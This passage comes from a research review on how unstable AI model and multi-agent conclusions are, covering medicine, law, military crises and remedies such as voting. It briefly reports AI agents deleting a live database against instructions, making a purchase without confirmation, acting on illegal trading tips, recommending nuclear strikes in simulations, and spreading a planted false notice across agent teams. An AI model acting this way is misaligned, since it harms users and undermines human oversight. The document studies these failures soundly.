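| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

These results come from groups whose members explained their estimates to each other. When members exchanged only numbers, 8 of 240 groups succeeded at the first task and 1 of 240 at the second. Each agent needed facts that only the others had, and although the numbers contained clues to those facts, the agents rarely worked them out.

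All three GPT-5.6 models were perfect on the first task and nearly always failed the second, so we can't infer much about one kind of group decision from a test on another. The second task is realistic, since two departments of the same company could easily record one contract in different units. But Gao set the models to low reasoning effort and never told the agents to agree, and the 40 runs cover only eight different problems.

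On the second task, 72 of the 240 groups that shared explanations had an accurate median even though their members still disagreed. A user who asked a single member for the group's conclusion could have received a wrong answer. Discussion also sometimes made the median less accurate. Of the 193 groups whose median was accurate at some point, 37 lost that accuracy in a later round, though some regained it.

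### How one agent's mistake becomes a shared premise

Agents in a group may agree on a false claim. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim when the agent's output states the claim or depends on it. The group reaches a "false consensus" when the share of agents that have adopted the claim stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds.

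Their model of how this happens resembles a model of an infectious disease. Let β be the chance that one colleague who has adopted the claim passes it on to an agent in a given round. If an agent reads messages from k such colleagues, and each has an independent chance of persuading it, then

chance of adopting the claim = 1 − (1 − β)^k

In groups where everyone reads everyone's messages, the researchers estimated that one mistaken colleague would persuade an agent 37% of the time (β = 0.37). At that rate, three would persuade it 75% of the time. An agent that had adopted the claim dropped it in only about 2.5% of rounds. Each time an agent reads the claim, it becomes more likely to believe it, even if its colleagues are all repeating one source and so add no evidence.

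Xie and colleagues measured this spread in six widely used programs for running teams of agents. In each program, they planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the claim, even in some teams that included a reviewer agent.

The experiment shows how far a mistake can spread, but not how often mistakes occur. It probably also overstates how far ordinary mistakes spread. Models are trained to give their instructions more weight than most other text, and the agents may have had no way to find out that the notice was out of date. A wrong delivery date in a refund case would be easier to catch, because an agent could look it up.

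Xie and colleagues also argue that a mistake becomes harder to correct over time. This is plausible, because the agents' later work builds on the mistake. But their evidence is the number of rounds that contained the mistake before someone stepped in, and that number normally rises the later someone steps in. It doesn't show that late corrections fail more often.

### Does the shape of the group matter?

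The shape of a group determines who reads whose messages. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, and in a mesh every agent can read all the others' messages. Xie and colleagues saw the planted claim move one agent at a time along chains but reach nearly every agent in meshes within three steps.

In stars, a claim that began with the central agent reached the whole group in both programs tested. When it began with one of the others, it reached only 10% of agents in one program and 16% in the other, because the central agent usually didn't pass it on. If a shop used a star, a mistake in the manager agent's summary of a claim would be far more dangerous than the same mistake in a helper's summary.

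A chain has a different weakness, because small errors can add up along it. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) had agents update a set of values over twelve steps. One agent carried out each step in the chain, while in the star and the mesh four agents attempted each step and the group combined their answers. The chain accumulated about 1.7 times as much error as the other two. Averaging explains this well, since the average of four independent errors is typically half as large as a single error. But the star and the mesh also used at least four times as many answers, so part of their advantage may come from the extra work rather than the shape.

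The star was the most sensitive to a change in the starting value. When the researchers added 15 to that value, the star's final value moved by 444 on average, compared with 238 for the chain and 247 for the mesh. Some movement is correct, because a different starting value should change the result, but the correct amount was the same for every shape. All of these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, which limits how far they apply to current agents.

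*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), by contrast, found in experiments on models of up to 9 billion parameters that the connections between agents predict little about what a group ends up believing, and that some models confidently agree on false claims. The studies conflict less than they seem to. Xie and colleagues found that a network's shape affects how fast a claim spreads and where it is most dangerous to start, but nearly all their groups ended up believing the claim whatever their shape. The averaging that Parks and Alharthi saw works on numerical errors that fall on both sides of the right answer, but it can't correct a false statement that every member repeats.

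### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Dividing up a task can change the conclusion even if every agent does its own part well. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents (a manager and eight programmers) that used the same model. The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

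No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each already costs $1,445 per patient. The comparison therefore measures which goal the agents gave up.

Teams sacrificed patients' safety more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A small gap on one task doesn't mean a team will behave like a single agent on another.

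Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on patient records, to notice harm, and to fix it when they noticed it. Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

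That result is weaker than it looks. The researchers used a Claude model to identify the behaviours from the records, and its input included how each run ended. This may have made it more likely to report neglect in runs that ended badly. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly. The study also used only Claude models.

Better evidence comes from experiments that changed how the teams worked. On the sepsis task, three of the five models returned to behaviour close to a single agent's when one programmer was made responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to edit any part of it. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. A shop could have a similar problem if one agent read the customer's message, a second applied the policy and a third made the payment, because each might assume that another had checked the delivery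 date.

### When more agents help

Additional agents correct errors when their mistakes are independent. Suppose k agents each estimate the value of a claim, with errors of typical size σ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors. If the errors average out to zero, the typical error of the group's average is

σ × √(1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ)

Using four agents instead of one halves the error if their errors are independent (ρ = 0). If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, four agents reduce the error by only 21%, and no number of agents can reduce it by more than 29%. If their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), adding agents doesn't reduce the error.

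If three agents are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 97% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% when they always make the same mistakes. On a misleading case that each agent gets right only 30% of the time, a majority vote among three independent agents lowers the chance of a correct decision to 22%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) applies the same reasoning to repeated runs of one model, where voting helps if the runs fail at different points.

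Evidence from several fields suggests that different models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer didn't always win the vote.

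A user who knew which model was best would lose accuracy by also consulting the other fourteen. Users may not know this in advance, however, so the comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) divides a team's error rate by that of a single agent, so a result above 1 means that the team adds errors. For the legal questions, with the best model as the single agent, the result is 15.7/9.5, or about 1.65.

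Buying models from several companies helps somewhat, because models from the same developer share more errors. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models also share more errors, so the models a careful buyer would choose may be among the least independent. Agents can share errors without communicating. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), researchers asked several models separately for trading advice, and the models tended to make the same mistake of being too optimistic about prices.

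Agents are more useful to each other when they have different information. In the first of Gao's staffing tasks, each agent knew something the others didn't, and explanations raised the share of successful groups from 36.7% in the second round to 91.7% in the tenth. Three refund agents that all read the same summary of a customer's order would share any mistake in it. If one opened the delivery record instead, it could find the right delivery date, but the customer would benefit only if the other two gave up the wrong date.

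## Which deployments raise the stakes?

Unstable conclusions cost most where a wrong one does lasting damage before anyone can catch it. A shop that wrongly refuses a refund can pay the customer a week later, but a patient who stays at home with a bleed around the brain may not survive the week. Six features of a deployment make instability more costly:

- The harm can't be undone.
- Nobody effectively checks the conclusion before it takes effect.
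- There is little time to ask again or get a second opinion.
- People without relevant training write the inputs.
- The decision-maker has a duty to treat like cases alike.
- Many people depend on the same agent.

Nearly all the evidence on instability in these settings comes from laboratory tests, where a bad answer hurts nobody. Most of these tests use models that answer one message without tools, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. Agents have done documented harm in real use, but a single bad outcome can't show whether another run or wording would have gone better.

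### Patients who write in their own words

Doctors learn to describe symptoms in a standard way, but patients make typos, exaggerate and hedge. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such habits change the medical advice that models give. They used 61 messages from cancer patients, which GPT-4 had helped to write, and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that affect only one sex. They altered each message in nine ways, such as adding dramatic language, hesitant language, typos or extra spaces, or capitalizing all the text.

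Four models answered each version at least three times. The researchers recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get something like a laboratory test. They also had the models answer the original messages again to measure how much the replies varied when the message stayed the same. Advice about managing at home changed 7.3 percentage points more often after an alteration than after a repeat. For the other two kinds of advice, the difference was about 3 points.

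Dramatic language changed advice about managing at home the most, by 12.9 points. A small Llama model wrote those versions and may have accidentally changed the medical facts in some of them, and a patient's tone can itself be clinical information. But fixed rules produced the versions with extra spaces (6.4 points) and capitals (5.4 points), and neither change can alter a symptom. The advice of these models, which date from 2024 or earlier, therefore shifted even when the medical facts stayed the same.

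MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* wrongly describes the result as a 7% to 9% rise in suggestions that patients manage at home. The figure counts changes in both directions, and changes towards less care account for 4.6 of the 7.3 points. Where the researchers had clinicians' answers for comparison, wrong changes towards less care rose by 4.1 points, but overall accuracy stayed about the same because other changes corrected mistakes. Those corrections would not help a patient who was wrongly advised to stay at home.

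Extra spaces also led to about 7 percentage points more errors for women than for men. In several versions, advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but more of the changes for women were towards too little care.

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that these problems get worse in conversation, based on a separate set of 1,333 cases in which alterations lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points. But accuracy in that set fell about as much when the models read a written case description (7.5 points) as when they questioned a simulated patient over several turns (7.6 points). The cases or the task, rather than the conversation, probably explain why the problems were worse in this set.

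Human doctors are inconsistent too, but perhaps not in this way. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the paper's senior author, told MIT News that in follow-up work the same kinds of change did not affect clinicians' accuracy. If that finding holds up, a clinic that replaced a nurse with one of these models would expose its patients to a new kind of error.

### Patients who must judge the answer themselves

Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home is usually the only person who checks the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people manage this in a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked which conditions they suspected and what care they would seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model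 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these users and named a relevant condition more often.

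Most of this gap probably has little to do with unstable answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and a model that receives different facts can reasonably give different advice.

In one pair of conversations, two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. A single pair can't show how often this happens, but it combines several of the features above. Neither user could have known that the other had received different advice, and a real patient would have had little time to find out.

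Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with models playing patients. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and situation, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none. Real people's results varied much more. Developers who test only with simulated patients could therefore underestimate how much advice will vary with real users.

### A health assistant for millions

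OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how its advice responded to details that should matter little or not at all. Doctors wrote 30 cases, each with and without test results. The researchers made 16 versions of each of these 60 descriptions by varying the patient's race and sex, adding obstacles such as a lack of insurance, or adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms. The assistant had to assign one of four levels of urgency to each of the 960 versions.

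In borderline cases, where the doctors considered two neighbouring levels acceptable, reassurance from family or friends raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 32 shifts after such a remark, 30 stayed within the acceptable range, which made the increase less dangerous. Race and sex had no significant effect, though there were too few errors to rule out an effect.

A more serious failure concerned a patient with suicidal thoughts. The assistant showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions that described only the patient's symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also included normal blood test results, even though such results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Repeated tests of either description alone would have made the assistant look perfectly consistent, so only comparing the two could reveal the fault.

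The study's best-known result is that the assistant recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that such figures depend heavily on how the model has to answer. In their own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to reply with a single letter, but in all 25 when it could reply freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 of 25 to all 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

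When Fraile Navarro and colleagues reran the original emergency cases on six models, the format had the opposite effect. The models recommended too little urgency in 17% of runs with the original format and 50% with free text. But every one of those free-text answers told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as care within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they can't overturn its result, but the 52% is a poor estimate of how often health chatbots miss emergencies. A clinic that converts a model's written advice into an urgency code should also test the codes, because the asthma result suggests that the advice may change when the model has to choose one.

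More recent models still miss some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on 150 responses per model to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

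Even a small error rate matters when so many people use these systems. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults said they consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. A fault in one conversation in a thousand would affect a thousand people in every million conversations. But none of these studies measured harm to patients. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, likewise notes that a study of self-diagnosis with ChatGPT found misleading answers but did not measure misdiagnosis or delayed treatment.

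### Courts and the duty to treat like cases alike

Judge James Shull settled a hard child custody question by tossing a coin, and the Supreme Court of Virginia removed him from office. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, use his case to explain why chance has no place in a judgment. Both parents were entitled to a decision based on reasons, whichever of them deserved to win.

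One study tested whether models decide hard cases partly by chance. It used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. A model summarized the facts and the best arguments for each side, with the names changed. Three models then chose which side should win, 20 times per case, using identical text and a temperature of zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

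A case counted as unstable in these percentages even if only one answer in 20 differed from the rest. Many of the unstable cases for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were roughly that close to unanimous. If a model favours one side in 19 runs out of 20, two of those runs chosen at random disagree 10% of the time. The cases were also unusually hard, since the judges themselves had disagreed. Because the text never changed, the experiment measures consistency across repeated runs and provides no evidence about rewording.

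A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair gave the arguments different weight. As with the scientific analyses that depended on a choice of measure, disagreement does not prove that either answer was badly reasoned. Such disagreement is still a problem in court, where a party could lose because of a variation in the software.

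Making these models more stable would not have made them accurate. They agreed with the court's actual decision in only 46% to 54% of runs, when chance alone would give 50%. Claude 3.5, by far the most stable, agreed with the court 52.9% of the time. A tribunal that relied on it would have treated identical cases alike more often, but would have matched the appeals courts hardly more often than by flipping a coin.

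### Military crises

Armed forces already use language models. US Central Command used Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). A Pentagon official said Maven has more than 100,000 users (*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper, 2026). Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks (*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio, 2026).

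Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, disputes the claim that Maven's targeting technology has reduced harm. The deaths are real, but a rise in deaths after the military adopts a system does not by itself show that the system caused it, let alone that unstable advice did. Evidence about stability has to come from simulations.

In an early experiment from *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had five models write free-form advice to an American president during a fictional crisis over Taiwan. A program scored how much the replies differed in meaning. All five models gave noticeably different advice when given the same prompt repeatedly. In one pair of replies, GPT-4 first proposed withdrawing a damaged destroyer and then proposed spending $200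 million on automated defences. Both replies also recommended talks through the United Nations, so we can't tell from a difference in text whether one plan was more dangerous.

The researchers also wrote 20 equivalent versions of the prompt and turned sampling off. The replies still differed, but less than they had for a single prompt at the default temperature of 1. For most of the models tested both ways, the rewordings caused about as much variation as sampling at a temperature of 0.2.

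*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes another early wargame, in which models played eight nations over 14 simulated days. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it.

The largest test so far covers nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose from fixed options in 151 situations written by experts. They varied the countries and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts, then ran each prompt five times on each model. In crises where a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use on some runs and neither on others.

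The researchers shuffled the order of the options on every run, which may explain some of this disagreement, though the models showed little preference for any position in the crisis questions. The situations also had no agreed right answers, so different choices could all be defensible. But a leader who saw only one answer would not know that the same model might have recommended something quite different a minute later. Nearly all the nuclear choices were threats, and actual use of nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers.

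More consistent models were not always more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer on all five runs for 72% of the crisis prompts, the highest rate of the eight models, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

A change of language can have a much larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had models advise a fictional country that was already winning a contest against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of 30 English runs and in none of 30 Japanese runs. A second experiment largely rules out slight changes of meaning in translation as the cause. Given the same English prompts, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

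The rise from 40% to 93% is perhaps the most worrying result, because telling a model to reason in English should make no difference when the prompt is already in English. But Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game, told the models that their leaders expected to win and mentioned no harm to people. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. The experiment is therefore better evidence of sensitivity to language than of what the models would recommend in a real war.

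Time pressure can also change a model's strategy. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that in 21 simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one. A deadline is a relevant fact, so changing strategy in response to it is not a failure of invariance. But a ministry can't assume that a model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline will stay restrained when time is short.

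### Money, purchases and company data

Most mistakes with money are easier to correct. In the Princeton experiment, which used simulated customers and payments, agents' most common violation on *τ-bench* was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A real airline could fix such an error once it noticed.

Rabanser and colleagues also list incidents from real use. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. A company can often return a purchase, but it may never recover a deleted database if it has no backup.

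An average can hide this difference. Rabanser and colleagues give each broken rule a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and calculate

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99 on safety. An agent that does something catastrophic on 1% of tasks also scores 0.99. Most companies would much rather have the first agent. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare disasters. The safety score can hide them too, so a buyer also needs to look at the violations themselves.

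Trivial changes in wording can also affect whether a model breaks the law. In one simulation, models traded for a struggling investment firm and received an illegal tip about a merger. When the firm's name was changed, one Llama model went from acting on the tip in fewer than half of its runs to acting on it in nearly nine in ten. Claude and GPT models refused to act on the tip under every wording, so a bank's choice of model would matter a great deal.

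### Does a human reviewer make instability harmless?

Many organizations plan to have a person approve whatever the agent recommends, but that person may not catch an unstable conclusion. A reviewer normally sees only one answer, and an unstable agent can argue well for either conclusion. The legal expert who read the models' conflicting answers side by side found nothing unsound in them, and a judge who saw only one answer would have had even less reason to object.

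How much a reviewer helps depends on two rates. Let e be the agent's error rate, c the share of its wrong conclusions that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right conclusions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. For a decision with two possible outcomes,

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the shop's agent is wrong on 10% of runs, and a clerk corrects half of its mistakes but overturns 2% of its correct decisions. The final error rate is 5% + 1.8% = 6.8%. If errors are independent, two customers with the same claim get different decisions about 13% of the time, compared with 18% without the clerk, so most of the inconsistency remains.

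The same clerk would increase the error rate of a more accurate agent. If the agent is wrong only 1% of the time, the final error rate is about 2.5%, with 0.5% from mistakes the clerk misses and 1.98% from correct answers the clerk changes. As agents improve, reviewers need to be more careful about when they intervene, even though they see fewer mistakes to learn from.

The evidence suggests that people often struggle to tell good advice from bad. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Some participants deferred too readily, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others ignored good advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly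 two-thirds or more of conversations, but only about a third of participants named one.

Professional training doesn't reliably solve this. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without, and another in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI did better alone than with the doctors. The studies measured accuracy rather than stability and used older systems, but they show that adding an expert does not guarantee a better decision.

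Review works better when the reviewer has independent evidence and enough time to use it. A clerk who opens the delivery record can correct the agent's date without knowing how the agent would have answered another message. An officer with two minutes to approve a target and only the agent's summary to go on can do little more than agree. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but as Jensen and colleagues point out, models could still shape the assessments and options those humans see.

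### Comparing the cases

The table below classifies typical uses by feature. The entries are judgments, and a particular deployment may differ. The number of "yes" entries is a poor way to rank the risks, because one irreversible mistake can outweigh many small ones. The most dangerous combination is irreversible harm with little time and no effective check, since each of these makes the others harder to manage. Scientific analysis usually avoids that combination because other researchers can recheck it later.

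| Use | Can't be undone | No effective check | Little time | Untrained writers | Duty to treat alike | Large scale | Documented harm described above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic refunds | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Varies | None |
| Health chatbot at home | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Yes | None |
| Sorting patients' messages for a clinic | Sometimes | Varies | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Varies | None |
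| Advising a judge | Sometimes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Varies | None |
| Advising in a military crisis | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Varies | Civilian deaths, with no shown link to unstable advice |
| Making purchases for a user | Rarely | Varies | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unauthorized purchase |
| Managing a company's database | Sometimes | Varies | No | No | No | Varies | Deleted database |

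## What makes conclusions more stable, and at what cost?

Each remedy reduces only some kinds of instability. Deterministic inference and voting over repeated runs reduce variation on identical input, while standard forms and training on reworded cases reduce the effect of wording. Referring a case to a person when the answers disagree can help with both, but it misses mistakes that the agent makes every time. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on single questions and only a few on systems that take actions.

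### Deterministic inference

Under deterministic inference, a model returns exactly the same text whenever it gets exactly the same input. This requires turning off sampling and using routines that add numbers in a fixed order, because a server's load can otherwise change that order. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that variation between runs persisted at temperature zero, where sampling is off.

A single request that needs such routines can slow every request in the same batch, cutting throughput by 56%, according to *LLM-42* (2026). In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the deterministic modes of two common serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Those modes use one slow, safe routine for each kind of calculation. Detent keeps faster routines and holds constant only the few settings that would otherwise depend on the load, which reduces the time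 to 1.04 to 1.17 times normal. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator changes the hardware, the software version or the settings.

The gain in stability can be small. With one program's standard settings, a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. A shop may benefit more from being able to replay the exact run that refused a customer's refund, provided it also saved what the tools returned.

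Turning off sampling does not keep a model's conclusions stable when the input is reworded. Yao and colleagues tested a small Llama model this way after training it on problems that listed the facts in the order needed to solve them. It scored 77.6% on problems in that order but only 37.8% when the same facts were listed in reverse.

Making an agent deterministic can make random variation look like sensitivity to wording. Suppose an agent approves 60% of valid claims at random, and the shop fixes its random seed. The same message now always gets the same decision, but adding a comma could change the agent's reasoning and reverse that decision. A test that repeats each message would show perfect consistency, although customers who word identical claims differently would still get different decisions.

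In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making determinism the default. They found that models that looked perfectly reliable on a single run of a standard prompt often failed when it was reworded, and that some dangerous replies appeared only after many samples. They also point out that sampling lets a model try several lines of reasoning. The first two findings are good reasons to test with many samples and wordings, but they don't rule out determinism once an agent is in use.

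### The arithmetic of voting

To vote, the scaffold runs the agent several times on the same case and takes the most common answer. If there are two possible decisions and each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of five runs is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five runs are right.

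| One run is right | Majority of five is right | Two single runs disagree | Two five-run votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 42% | 27.3% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 48% | 43.3% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 32% | 10.9% |

Taking the majority answer from five independent runs raises a 70% success rate to 84% but lowers a 40% rate to 32%. Voting makes the agent more consistent in both cases because it favors the answer the agent usually gives. With 101 runs, the 40% rate would fall to about 2%.

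If a single answer were right 70% of the time for half of a shop's claims and 40% of the time for the other half, voting would raise overall accuracy only from 55% to 57.7%. Customers with the harder claims would be worse off, and asking again would help them less than before.

An agent has to be right more than 50% of the time for voting to favor the right answer only when there are two possible answers. If an agent gives the right refund amount 40% of the time and its wrong amounts are scattered, the right amount can still get more votes than any other.

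### Why runs of one model are not independent

Runs use different random numbers but the same training, instructions and wording. If those shared factors lead the model to misread a claim, it will tend to misread the claim in every run.

Results from *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-step tasks in real products, show how much the gain from majority voting depends on runs being independent. The best of its 11 models, Kimi-K3, succeeded on 73.8% of attempts. If its runs were independent, at least two of three would succeed 83.0% of the time. But it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.6% of tasks and all three times on 58.8%, which implies at least two successes on 74.9%. Requiring a majority would therefore have added about one percentage point instead of nine.

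In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models cast votes on behalf of people. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and using five runs instead of one did not significantly change the error rate for the worst-represented group.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes n correlated votes are worth, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them:

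effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors in a thousand votes have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, those votes are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured far higher correlations when small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 runs were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent runs.

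Voting also multiplies the amount of computation. If each of five runs can issue a refund, the shop might pay five times, so the runs have to either propose a decision or work on copies of the database, and the scaffold then acts once.

### What different models add

Combining different models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. In the same estimation test, the correlation between different models' errors was 0.591, which makes 30 estimates worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models grading other models' work were worth about two independent judges, and that their majority vote was not meaningfully more accurate than the best single model. For the trading advice in *Unanimously Bullish*, the majority of three models was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

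Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out a hard limit. If every model is wrong on a share β of questions, then no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than

1 − β

of them. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models in the test failed, so even a perfect choice among their answers would have been right at most 94.8% of the time.

Getting near that limit requires knowing which model to trust on which question. On a mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and at least one of the 15 was right on 96.7% of the questions. Chen tried four programs that choose a model for each question, and they closed almost none of that gap. One of them, itself a language model, chose the best overall model every time.

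These tests all examine answers or judgments rather than agents using tools. de Zarzà and colleagues recommend combining models that are sensitive to different kinds of rewording, but did not test the idea.

### Voting over rewordings

The scaffold can also reword the customer's message several times, get an answer for each version and use the most common answer. This might help a customer whose terse message the agent always refuses, because the agent may approve most of the reworded versions.

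Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, explain why this differs from repeating one wording. When K numerical answers are averaged and each has the same random variance,

mean squared error = (average bias)² + variance / K

Repeating one wording shrinks the second term but does not change that wording's bias. Using several wordings replaces that bias with the average of their biases, which may be smaller or larger.

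Yao and colleagues compared voting over eight paraphrases with their own training method, using arithmetic problems:

| Remedy | Solving order | Random order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| Vote over eight paraphrases | 64.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Training on varied versions | 80.8% | 80.0% | 80.8% |

Voting nearly removed the effect of order on accuracy, but it lowered accuracy by 13 points on the problems the model had handled best. The researchers attribute this drop to paraphrases that changed a helpful order.

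Li and colleagues tested a language model that controls a simulated robot, which is closer to an agent because it acts over many steps. It succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with the instruction used in training and 47.6% with a paraphrase. Choosing the most typical of the actions proposed for three paraphrases raised this to 53.2%, an increase that could be due to chance. Sampling one paraphrase four times and choosing in the same way gave 58.0%, still far below the original rate. On a related model, processing four instructions took 2.98 times the resources of processing one, even when they ran together.

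One of the researchers judged that about a third of the paraphrases had changed the task, but the loss was similar for the rest.

### Standard forms and code

The shop could have the model extract the same three fields from every message: delivery date, date of the fault, and cause. A short program would then count the days and apply the 30-day rule. The program would give the same decision whenever the fields had the same values, so any remaining instability would come from how the model fills them in.

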